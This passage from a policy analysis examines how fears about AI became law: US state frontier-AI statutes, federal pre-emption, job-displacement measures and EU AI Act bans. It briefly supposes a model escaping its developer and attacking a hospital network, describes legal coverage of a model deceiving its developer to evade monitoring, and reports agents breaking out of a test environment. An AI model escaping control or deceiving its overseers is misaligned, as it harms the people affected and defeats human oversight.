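| An amateur follows a model's instructions to make and release a virus that kills thousands | Yes | Probably, since there was one release | Yes, expert help with a biological weapon | Yes |
| A model escapes its developer and disables a hospital network, and 60 patients die | Yes | Yes | Yes, a cyberattack and an escape | Yes |
| Over twenty years, courts, ministries and banks leave more and more decisions to AI, until people have little influence over them | None that anyone could count | No | No, because people handed over control willingly | No |
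| AI replaces so many workers that spending falls and stock markets crash | Probably not | No | No | No |

The pandemic is the clearest case, but a developer could still dispute it. The law excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The developer might have a defense if the amateur could have found the same recipe in a textbook, but not if the only other source was a rival's chatbot, since that is also a foundation model.

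The economic collapse would not be covered. Under the statute, a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage, and lost wages would be hard to count as property damage either. But the cause of a loss matters as much as its size, and a model that broke into a payment system on its own and stole $2 billion would be covered.

The slow loss of influence is the furthest from the definition. People who fear it mostly fear a gradual harm with no specific date, so requiring a single incident excludes almost the whole concern. Changing the numbers, whether to 5 deaths or 5,000, would not bring it in. New York and Illinois copied the definition nearly word for word, so all three states have the same gap.

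Companies must plan for the second disaster, but they may not have to report a real escape. SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring also counts, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, and the agents deceived nobody, California had no right to a report. SB 1047 would have covered an escape much more easily, because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, provided this increased the risk of critical harm.

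### How a speculative fear got into a statute

SB 53 became a law about widespread harm from malicious users and loss of control, although the committee that analysed it called these "less-established risks" and observed that bias, deepfakes, privacy violations and job displacement had already happened.

Fears of catastrophe became law partly because lawmakers could attach numbers to them. "Catastrophe" has no agreed general definition, but an investigator can count 50 casualties, a company can estimate its computing power, and its accounts show whether revenue passed $500 million. The numbers are somewhat arbitrary, and SB 53 doesn't explain why it uses 50 people rather than 40. SB 1047 used "mass casualties" without defining the phrase and ended its list of harms with "other grave harms" of comparable severity. SB 53 has no such catch-all, so its list is complete.

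Few companies have to comply with SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies publicly objected to this too, arguing that small developers can also build dangerous models and giving the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The working group had made much the same point when it cautioned against thresholds based on company size. But a wider law would have had many more opponents. Restaurant chains and hospitals, for example, have no reason to lobby against SB 53 because it doesn't cover them.

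The bill's sponsors, Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, were also organised and technically competent. A commission chosen by Governor Newsom had endorsed the bill's approach, so he could sign it without appearing to give in, even though he had vetoed an earlier bill on the same subject.

Most of all, the duties were close to what the leading companies already did. The legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice. Anthropic wrote in its letter of support that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It still argued for a law, because competition could tempt companies to abandon these practices. That is reasonable, but SB 53 only partly deals with the temptation. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes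 the new version and a justification within 30 days.

This only partly fits institutional filtering. SB 1047 and New York's original bill also had a responsible party, a trigger, a required act and an enforcer, and both reached the governor's desk. In both states the legislature accepted a hard limit and the governor turned it into a procedural duty. Defenders of the filtering hypothesis can fairly reply that "unreasonable risk" is hard for an inspector to check, whereas anyone can see whether a framework is on a website. But California's deleted audits were easy enough to enforce that Illinois enacted them the next year with the two companies' support, so their deletion had more to do with who objected than with drafting.

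### Too weak to prevent anything?

The obvious complaint from people who take the danger seriously is that none of the three laws lets a state stop a dangerous model. Each company decides what level of risk it will accept, and the state can punish it for breaking its own rules but not for having bad ones. For the smallest company that has to publish a framework, SB 53's maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, less than a day's income. The confidential summaries on internal use are exempt from public records requests, so outside researchers won't see them.

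Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois approach to American securities law, which makes companies disclose facts and leaves buyers to judge them. It also notes that California and New York have no clear mechanism yet for checking that a developer follows its own framework. The Illinois audit provides one. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have no financial interest in the company, can see unredacted documents and must describe any material departures from the law's requirements. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. But the auditor checks only compliance, so a company that follows a weak framework would probably pass.

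In a September 2026 letter, the laws' sponsors urged the leading developers to slow down together, which suggests they agree that the laws fall short.

Supporters of SB 53 can answer that they never presented it as a way to prevent catastrophe. The legislature stated that its intent was to create more transparency. The working group drew a comparison with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it. If a developer's tests show that its model could help someone make a pathogen, SB 53 makes it illegal to mislead the public about this and protects the safety staff who report the danger. These measures are useful to a government that has yet to write stricter rules, but less so if the first serious incident is also the catastrophe.

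Even so, the laws impose procedural duties, which are one grade below what both legislatures first passed. They cover sudden disasters involving the biggest companies' models well, but barely cover gradual ones.

### Do catastrophes crowd out present harms?

Other critics think lawmakers should not spend time on catastrophe at all. They worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom software already harms, for example by refusing them a loan or a job. This is plausible if attention is as scarce as Hilgartner and Bosk thought.

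The best direct evidence suggests otherwise. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

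This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that the public has a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, because a person can worry about two things at once more easily than a committee can hold two hearings at once. Reading a headline in an experiment also differs from two years of news coverage.

California's experience suggests that concern about catastrophe did little to crowd out concern about present harms. Within weeks of signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots and vetoed a bill on software that manages workers. Critics would predict the veto, but the workplace bill had its own opponents among employers, and nothing suggests that it failed because SB 53 had passed. The state federation of labour unions, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction were among SB 53's registered supporters. Their members care mostly about present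 harms, and presumably did not think they were helping a rival cause.

The critics have a better case in Europe, where the Code of Practice dropped discrimination from its list of mandatory risks, although the AI Act deals with it elsewhere. The American laws raise a narrower problem. A politician who has voted for an "AI safety" law may feel that the subject is finished, although the law does nothing about biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi did not test politicians, and an experiment that did would be useful.

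### Washington tries to override the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject. Both are forms of *pre-emption*. The House passed the ten-year moratorium in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, and the Senate rejected it that July. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, but failed.

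President Trump's executive order of December 2025 was the next attempt. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the order relies mainly on lawsuits against the states. It also told the Commerce Department to list state laws that conflict with federal policy, including any that might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech by forcing developers to disclose information. SB 53 consists mostly of such disclosure requirements. The order also called for a federal law that would override conflicting state rules but spare those on child safety, and it did not promise the same for rules on catastrophe.

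Almost a year later SB 53 is still in force, and Congress has passed no law to override it. Illinois adopted a stricter law despite the threat. According to Capitol News Illinois, the law's sponsors hoped to advance a national standard that they thought the federal government had failed to provide. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress meets. Democrats will control both houses, but a pre-emption bill could still attract members of both parties if it came with federal safety rules. Anthropic told California's legislators that ideally the subject would be handled federally, although Amodei's outline would let states go further.

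The states have left room for a compromise with the federal government. California and New York may let a company satisfy their incident-reporting rules by following federal ones that are at least as strict. Illinois may do the same for its whole law, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits. California's SB 53 overrides any city or county law adopted after the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The White House would like to override California's law in a similar way.

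## What did the fear of losing jobs turn into?

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and want the government to protect workers. Mass layoffs do not qualify as a catastrophe under the state laws on AI catastrophes, so that protection would have to come from employment law. But neither the EU nor Congress has passed a law that stops an ordinary private employer from replacing staff with software.

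Legislators have passed or proposed many weaker measures. The table lists the main ones by kind of provision, from weakest to strongest. It includes one bill that has not passed, graded as if it had.

| Response | Strength | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining in the US AI Action Plan | Named in a strategy | White House policy since July 2025, without legal force |
| Question about automation on New York's layoff form | Reporting duty, though employers may doubt that it binds them | In use since March 2025 |
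| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a federal bill | Reporting duty | Introduced in both chambers of Congress, not passed |
| California's SB 951, on layoff notices | Reporting duty | Signed in September, applies from July 2027 |
| EU AI Act's rules on software that hires and manages people | Procedural duty | Apply from December 2027 |
| California's SB 947, on automated discipline and dismissal | Procedural duty | Signed in September |
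| California's SB 928 and AB 2148, on teaching staff | Ban | Signed in September |
| Illinois's law on AI therapy | Ban | In force since August 2025 |

The bans protect a few occupations, but most laws that apply to all employers let them replace any worker with AI.

### Retraining, and who pays for it

The White House's AI Action Plan tells the Labor Department to use money it already controls to fund rapid retraining for people who lose jobs to AI. It also asks the Treasury to clarify that employers can pay for AI training tax-free, and it plans a research hub on AI and the labour market. Organisations had asked for retraining in their comments on the plan. But the plan gives nobody a right to any of this, so a claims handler who loses her job to software cannot demand a course. Even if she gets one, it will help her little unless employers are still hiring when she finishes.

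Senate Democrats have proposed firmer versions. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI. The presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers endorsed it in Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden's bill would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

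Wyden's bill uses the unemployment rate as its trigger and Kelly's fund charges an industry as a whole, so neither requires proof of which software replaced which worker. This makes the bills much easier to administer. But under Wyden's trigger, an illustrator whose commissions stop while the rest of the economy is doing well would get no extra weeks of benefits. Both bills help people after they have lost their jobs.

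### New York's empty checkbox

New York requires many employers to file a WARN notice, named after the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, before a mass layoff. In January 2025 Governor Hochul told the state's labour department to collect more information from these employers. Since March 2025 the form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer who ticks it must name the technology.

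Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reports that in nearly a year the state received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting almost 28,300 workers. None of those employers ticked the box. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still reported none on 3 December, though this may be the same one-year count.

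Employers give a very different account in the job cuts they announce across the country, which are tracked by the firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas and also cited by Giella. They blamed AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. Some of those jobs were very likely in New York.

National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) gives some legal reasons for employers' silence. The state changed the form without changing the statute, so employers may think the question is optional. The form doesn't define automation, and employers may also wonder whether AI has to be the only cause of the layoffs. The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) would write the question into the statute, which would at least settle whether it is mandatory.

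Clearer drafting would not remove employers' incentive to leave the box empty. When the state announced the policy, Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) said employers would probably be reluctant to admit that AI was behind job cuts. An executive who talks about savings from AI may please investors, but saying the same thing in a layoff notice doesn't benefit the company and may annoy a union. Amazon told its staff that it expected AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce", in a passage quoted in Senator Bernie Sanders' *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), but that forecast doesn't prove that AI caused any particular layoff.

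Some companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, since it sounds better than admitting to weak sales. That could make the national figure too high, for the same sort of reason that New York's is too low.

### When does AI cause a layoff?

Even an honest employer can find the question hard. Suppose a company employs 400 people to answer customers' calls. Sales fall, and the number of calls drops by 20%. The company also installs a chatbot that handles a quarter of whatever calls come in. It now needs

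400 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 240 people,

so it lays off 160. If we count the fall in sales first, it removes 80 jobs and the chatbot removes the other 80. If we count the chatbot first, it removes 100 jobs and the fall in sales removes 60. AI therefore caused 50% of the layoffs or 62.5% of them, and better records would not tell us which, because the two causes multiply each other. The company may also have bought the chatbot because sales were falling.

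Legislators still have to pick a threshold. California's SB 951 amends the state's layoff-notice law so that employers must disclose AI's role when it "wholly or substantially" causes the displacement, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). A union's lawyer could argue that 80 jobs out of 160 is substantial, and the company's lawyer could disagree. New York's word, "contributed", would clearly cover this employer, but it would also cover one whose software had replaced two people out of 160.

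Unlike New York, California has put its question about AI in a statute, and the state's employment department must publish quarterly summaries of the answers. But according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, by the employment law firm Littler, SB 951 leaves the coverage thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties unchanged. A company that cuts too few jobs to trigger a notice therefore doesn't have to answer the question.

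American law has dealt with a similar question about imports. Under the Trade Act of 1974, workers who thought foreign competition had cost them their jobs could petition the Labor Department for training and income support. Officials investigated whether imports had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs, even if they were not the largest cause. The department made such judgments for decades before Congress let its power to certify new groups lapse in 2022, so the difficulty of proving cause doesn't rule out a law. I would guess most officials would agree that the scheme was workable because employers neither decided whether imports had contributed nor paid if they had.

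The federal Clarity Act would go back to asking employers. Companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the totals. Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in the Senate in 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced it in the House in June 2026.

Layoffs are also only part of the loss. Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported on a survey of firms in the region in which very few had laid anyone off because of AI, but some had scaled back hiring. Layoff notices don't cover jobs that companies never advertise. New York's legislature passed a bill in its 2026 session to count those jobs too. According to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), listed companies and businesses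 with more than 50 employees would have to report every year on workers displaced, hours cut, jobs created and vacancies left unfilled because of AI. The bill was waiting for Hochul's signature in late August.

### What the EU could and couldn't do

The EU AI Act classes software as high-risk if employers use it to recruit, promote or dismiss people, to assign tasks according to their behaviour or traits, or to monitor their performance. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such software on them, in addition to meeting the usual duties for high-risk systems. From December 2027 a warehouse worker in Lyon will therefore have some protection against software that picks which packers to dismiss, but none against a system that does the packing.

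Part of the reason is the Act's legal basis. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and the AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows laws that help the single market work. The same article excludes measures "relating to the rights and interests of employed persons". How far this exclusion reaches is debatable, since the Act contains some duties towards workers, but it would clearly cover a rule on whom a company may dismiss. Such a rule would have to be based on the treaty's social policy article, which requires national governments to agree unanimously on protection against dismissal.

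This explains why the limit is not in the AI Act, but not why the EU hasn't tried to pass one separately, since lawmakers have used the social policy article for a related problem. Under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers people who work through apps for delivery or taxi rides, only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. But that directive, too, regulates how companies dismiss people and still lets them reduce the number of workers they need.

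### California tries twice

California's SB 7, which the legislature passed in 2025, was not subject to the limits of EU treaties. It would have made employers responsible, and their duties would not have depended on proof that AI had cost anyone a job. Employers would have had to notify workers before using automated systems for decisions such as hiring, pay and discipline, and could not have relied solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone.

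Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that the notice requirement was unfocused and covered even harmless tools, and that the restrictions were too broad. His objections were close to the employers' complaints about cost, so the bill's failure had much to do with opposition to the burden and nothing to do with legal obstacles.

Less than a year later Newsom signed SB 947, which California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) describes as a new version of the same bill. The law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely on one primarily, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, again over compliance costs and penalties. The national head of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, said companies had spent millions trying to defeat the package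 of bills.

The governor and the main complaint were the same, so employers' opposition doesn't decide the outcome by itself either. But the bill had changed. Newsom's office, the unions and Xinhua all describe SB 947 by its rule on discipline and dismissal, and none of them mentions the broad advance notice that Newsom had criticised. Circumstances had changed too. Companies were blaming AI for far more job cuts than a year earlier, and Newsom had issued an executive order in May on preparing workers for disruption. One governor's change of mind isn't enough to tell which of these changes mattered most.

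SB 947 does very little to stop companies from replacing workers with AI. The company with the call centre could still lay off its 160 people, as long as a manager made the decision.

### A limit that applies to private employers

A bill before the New York legislature, the "automation displacement protection act", comes closer to addressing what people fear. National Law Review describes it as covering businesses with at least 50 full-time employees in the state. It would apply when, within twelve months, AI or other automation causes, "in whole or in substantial part", the loss of positions, or of hours equal to a quarter or more of total workforce time. The employer would have to give notice, describe the tasks it was automating and name the supplier. Workers would then get 90 days of continued employment or equivalent wages, or a place in a retraining programme. An employer who wilfully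 broke the rules could pay up to $10,000 a day and lose state grants, loans and tax incentives for five years.

The bill had not passed when National Law Review wrote about it in May. It would delay replacement by three months at most, but that would still be expensive for employers, who usually buy the software to save on wages. A checkbox costs them nothing, which helps explain why legislators find it easier to pass.

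The bill also shows how hard it is to find a responsible party. It works when an employer introduces AI and then cuts a worker's job. A freelance translator whose clients switch to a chatbot has no employer to send the notice. If a travel agency closes because a rival with five employees and a lot of software undercut it, its staff lose their jobs even though their employer never automated anything and the rival dismissed nobody.

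### Would limits do more harm than good?

People who think such laws unnecessary can point out that the damage so far is modest. In Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), experts expect changes in what people do at work more than mass unemployment. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI since May 2023, against 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres. American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month.

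The comparison with construction is less reassuring than it looks, because a laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to become an electrician in Virginia, and the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, also notes that the bank has not shown how it counts these layoffs. The New York Fed's survey found few layoffs, but firms in it expected more, especially among workers with a college degree.

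The stronger objection is that limits would hurt people who are looking for work. An employer who knows that dismissals will be slow and costly has a reason not to hire. Early signs suggest that AI is already hurting job seekers. Faisal reports an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19% below where it would otherwise have been. A law that protected current staff could make that worse. It could also shift business to new companies that never had the staff, and customers would pay more for services that software could provide cheaply.

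Losing a job does lasting harm to many people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, writes that workers aged 35 and over are hit hardest, and that displaced workers need about five weeks longer to find a new job. Companies don't count that harm when they work out what they will save. The evidence supports a short delay before layoffs, with wages or training, more than it supports a ban. It supports public aid for displaced workers more still, because employers who don't pay for that aid have no reason to avoid hiring.

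### Protecting jobs by another name

Some workers have won real limits on replacement, mostly by asking for something else.

Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023, and AI was one of the main disputes. Under the contract that ended the strike, AI cannot count as a writer, and studios cannot require writers to use it. A studio must also tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material. The most effective clause prevents studios from using AI text to reduce a writer's pay or credit. Rewriting normally pays less than writing a first draft, so without this clause a studio could have a chatbot produce a poor script and then hire someone cheaply to fix it. The clause removes much of that saving.

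The actors' contract, agreed that November after their own strike, required consent and pay for digital replicas. A studio that used a replica of an actor it employed had to pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked, and it could not count replicas of extras toward the required number of human extras.

These terms did most of what a statute would have to do. They specified the responsible studio, the act that triggered its duties and the payment, and unions could enforce them through arbitration. Nobody had to prove that a writer had lost her job to AI, because the duties began when the studio used the software. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and fewer than 6% of American private-sector workers belonged to a union in 2024. Both contracts also ran only until mid-2026.

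The actors' union has since pursued much the same interest by backing a law framed as honesty towards consumers. The New York law fines advertisers up to $5,000 if they don't disclose that a person in an advertisement is AI-generated, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hochul, Trump Poised for Clash on AI Regulation* (2025). Amazon and Microsoft opposed it. Advertisers may still use AI-generated people, so the law protects actors only if viewers or brands dislike the label.

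Safety has been a more powerful argument. A 2025 Illinois law allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for paperwork and some other support, but AI may not talk to clients as a therapist or make treatment decisions on its own, and each violation can carry a fine of up to $10,000. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) finds that both Republican-run and Democratic-run states are passing laws on AI in mental health and professional licensing, in a year when broad rules against algorithmic discrimination nearly collapsed.

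California applied the idea to several other occupations in September 2026. The union federation lists SB 928, which bars the California State University from replacing faculty with AI, and AB 2148, which requires public school employees and contractors to be people. Licensed health professionals must keep making the decisions in clinical practice. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes another law, which bars lawyers from handing core legal work entirely to AI. AB 1609 requires ordinary businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request. A union, the Communications Workers of America, sponsored the bill, but the law gives this right to customers.

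Licensing laws avoid most of the obstacles. They regulate who may do a task, so why a job disappeared doesn't matter. Often a licensing board already exists and can enforce them. The laws on schools and the state university place the duty on public employers, so private companies have less reason to object. Patients and parents are also more sympathetic beneficiaries than a union protecting its members' wages.

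The safety argument is often sincere, and sometimes right. But economists have long complained that licensing raises prices and keeps competitors out, and a rule that reserves therapy for licensed therapists doesn't help people who can't afford one. The argument also depends on humans being safer. If software became better than the average practitioner at some task, the rule would lose its public justification, though the people whose jobs depended on it would presumably still defend it. Warehouse workers and call handlers can't use the argument, because hardly anyone thinks it is dangerous for a machine to pack boxes or answer calls.

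### What the midterms changed

The November 2026 elections have not yet changed any law on AI and employment, but they have changed who will control the federal bills. The Clarity Act and the proposals by Kelly and Wyden, like all pending bills, will lapse unless the current Congress passes them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

They would do so in a friendlier Congress, since Kelly and Wyden are Democrats and their party will control both chambers. Wyden is also the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, which handles taxes and unemployment insurance, and would normally become its chair. None of the three bills would stop employers from replacing workers. The Clarity Act asks the least of employers and has sponsors from both parties, so it probably has the best chance of getting President Trump's signature, whereas Kelly's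 bill would tax the companies that the administration wants to encourage.

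## What did the demand for dignity turn into?

Someone who keeps her job can still object if her employer uses a camera that rates her mood, or a program that turns a year of her work into a number. Outside work, people object to police cameras that recognise their faces, to advertising that manipulates them, and to decisions about their benefits that nobody seems to have thought about. People often describe these objections as a matter of dignity, because they feel treated as things to measure or steer.

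The demand for dignity is awkward to write into law, because a law needs a defined harm. If a camera correctly identifies a man on his way to the shops, he has lost no money and suffered no injury, and he may never find out.

### What the word does in law

Article 1 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights declares human dignity inviolable and requires that it be respected and protected. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and national governments when they apply EU law. An applicant who feels humiliated by a company's software could not normally sue the company under Article 1 alone.

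The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, made dignity the first principle of its convention on AI. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those that signed it in September 2024, according to EU Monitor. Article 7 requires governments to adopt or maintain measures to respect dignity and individual autonomy. In its official commentary, the Council of Europe (2024) says that AI should not reduce people to "mere data points", or imitate human beings in a way that interferes with dignity. But it also says that the drafters deliberately kept the principles general, that the convention creates no new human rights, and that a government can comply by keeping laws it already has.

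Critics think dignity is too vague to enforce. In 2003 the bioethicist Ruth Macklin called it a useless concept in medical ethics because it added nothing to respect for people and their choices. Both sides of a dispute can also claim it. When a French town banned dwarf-throwing in the 1990s, the country's highest administrative court upheld the ban on the grounds of dignity. Manuel Wackenheim, who earned his living by being thrown, argued that losing his job was the real affront to his dignity. He took the case to the UN Human Rights Committee and lost.

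Others point out that dignity has supported enforceable bans for decades. The city of Bonn prohibited a laser game in which players pretended to kill each other, and in 2004 the EU's Court of Justice accepted dignity as sufficient reason for the ban, although the game was legal in Britain. The ban worked because it named a particular game. In 1969 Germany's constitutional court wrote that the state may not register and catalogue a citizen's whole personality, which sounds much like an objection to social scoring. But it allowed the household survey that had prompted the case, because the questions did not go that far.

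Dignity therefore seems to work better as a reason for writing a ban than as a test for an inspector to apply. Recital 28 of the AI Act gives respect for human dignity as one reason for the bans in Article 5, but the article lists specific practices and never uses the word. An inspector has to find out whether a camera infers emotions in an office, which is much easier than deciding whether the office respects dignity. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal article, argues that the convention's broadly worded principles can guide the development of human rights standards. That may well happen, but only after somebody with a grievance brings a case.

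The EU also has no general power to legislate on dignity. According to *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the bans that concern police use of biometrics and crime prediction rest on the EU's power over data protection, and the others on its power over the single market. This is partly why Article 5 reads like product regulation and refers to placing systems on the market.

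### Face recognition in public places

In January 2021 the Commission registered a European citizens' initiative, a kind of official petition, from the Reclaim Your Face coalition, led by the digital rights network EDRi. The organisers wanted a law to permanently end "indiscriminate and arbitrarily-targeted uses" of biometric data that can lead to mass surveillance (European Commission, 2021). Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as a face or a way of walking. The ban would have applied to public and private bodies (Wahl, 2021). The demand was fairly precise, though it left open who would decide which uses were indiscriminate.

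Statewatch's *EU* (2021) explains that the campaign needed a million signatures to oblige the Commission to respond and the European Parliament to debate the subject, though neither would have had to pass a law. By the deadline on 1 August 2022 it had almost 80,000, nearly 30,000 of them from Germany. Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022) points out that only six of about 90 such initiatives had ever reached a million, and that all six had used targeted advertising on social media. Reclaim Your Face refused to use it because it objects to that kind of tracking.

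The campaign did far better with politicians than with the public. It claims credit for the partial ban in the Commission's draft of April 2021, two months after it began collecting signatures. It can take only part of the credit, because the Commission had already raised the subject in its 2020 White Paper. But the coalition grew to 76 organisations, and support for its demand soon followed. The EU's data protection authorities called for a ban in June 2021, Parliament backed one in a non-binding vote that October, and by May 2022 both lead members of Parliament on the Act were in favour.

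The table shows how the demand changed during the negotiations. "Live" facial recognition compares faces with a database as people walk past, while recognition from recordings does this afterwards.

| Stage | Who may not use live recognition in public | Exceptions for live use | Recognition from recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign, 2021 | Anyone, if it can lead to mass surveillance | None | Same rule as live use |
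| Commission's draft, April 2021 | Police and others enforcing the law | Searching for crime victims and missing children, preventing an imminent threat, finding suspects in 32 types of crime | Allowed as high-risk |
| National governments, December 2022 | Police and others enforcing the law | The same, somewhat widened, and national security left outside the Act | Allowed as high-risk |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Anyone | None | Banned, unless a court approves a search linked to a serious crime |
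| Final Act, 2024 | Police and others enforcing the law | Victims and missing people, imminent threats, suspects in 16 types of crime, and national security outside the Act | Allowed as high-risk, with approval needed for some searches |

The Commission left private operators and recordings out of the ban from the start, and national governments then excluded national security. Parliament restored most of what the campaign had wanted, but the final negotiations removed nearly all of it. Parliament did get tighter exceptions. The draft would have let police search for people suspected of crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The final text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, raises this to four years and refers to a shorter list of crimes. A court or independent authority must approve each use, though in urgent cases approval can come afterwards. The exceptions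 also apply only in countries that pass a law allowing them, so a national parliament can keep the ban complete by not passing one.

Suppose a city holds a street festival and several organisations would like to recognise faces in the crowd.

- **Police are looking for a missing child.** They may scan the crowd live, with approval, if national law allows it.
- **Police are looking for pickpockets.** Simple theft is not among the 16 types of crime, so they may not scan live. They may film the festival and search the recording the next day. If they are trying to identify a suspect for the first time from facts linked to the crime, the Act does not even require a judge's approval.
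- **A shop wants to spot people it has barred.** The ban does not apply, because the shop is not enforcing the law. Data protection law is the main obstacle, since it usually requires explicit consent.
- **An intelligence service is watching for threats to national security.** The Act does not apply.

Lawmakers have postponed the Act's conditions on searching recordings, along with other high-risk duties, to December 2027. Until then, police must follow data protection law, which allows such searches only when strictly necessary.

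Finding a missing child is the best argument for the exceptions, and few politicians would want to explain to her parents why the cameras were off. The strongest objection is that software can find one child only by scanning everyone. A city that wants the option must install the cameras and maintain the database beforehand, and people who walk past can't tell whether the system is on. The campaign wanted the equipment not to exist, but a ban with exceptions only limits how often police use it.

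The exclusion of national security is harder to assess. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* traces it to the last stage of the negotiations. It argues that other laws may limit the exclusion's effect, and that national and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. The exclusion covers only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. Under Recital 24, a system that police also use for ordinary crime falls under the Act, but outsiders will find it hard to check how a counter-terrorism unit uses its software.

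### Moods, scores and scraped photographs

The Commission's draft mostly required organisations to tell people when they used emotion recognition systems. Parliament voted to add a ban on these systems in workplaces, schools, policing and border control. The final Act kept the ban in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It allows emotion recognition elsewhere, including by police and at borders, but classes it as high-risk. Organisations must then meet the duties for high-risk systems and generally also tell people that the system is there.

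The reasons in Recital 44 don't explain very well why the ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools but not borders. The recital cites weak science, since people show emotions differently across cultures and situations, and the limited power of workers and pupils to refuse. An asylum seeker at a border has even less power than an office worker, and the science is no better there. But the national governments that run the borders were also negotiating the text.

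Lawmakers widened the ban on social scoring. The draft covered only scoring by public authorities or on their behalf, and the final Act covers companies too. The ban applies to systems that evaluate people over time from their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The score must also lead to bad treatment that is either in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what the person did. A city that refuses nursery places to parents who return library books late is breaking the law, because the setting is unrelated. It is probably legal for a bank to refuse a loan to someone who missed payments on their last one.

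Welfare fraud checks are a harder case. Suppose software flags a single mother for investigation because of her income and household. She could call this unjustified, and the agency could answer that it investigates many people and most have nothing to fear. A court would have to decide what is proportionate, which is the kind of judgment that critics of dignity wanted to avoid. But it would be judging a single decision from a case file, as courts routinely do.

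The Act also bans building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet or security cameras. The Commission's draft had no such ban. Parliament added it, and it became law without exceptions. Campaigners could blame Clearview AI, an American company that built its database this way and sold access to police. Data protection authorities in Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022. This fits Stone's argument that problems advance faster when someone is clearly to blame. The ban was also easy for European lawmakers to accept, because regulators already considered the practice illegal and European police forces did not depend on being allowed to do it.

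*Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) points out that the final Act has more bans than the Commission proposed. The number rose from four to eight, and in 2026 lawmakers added another ban, on tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. All carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The concern for dignity therefore got the top grade for strength several times, but each time for a particular practice and usually in particular places.

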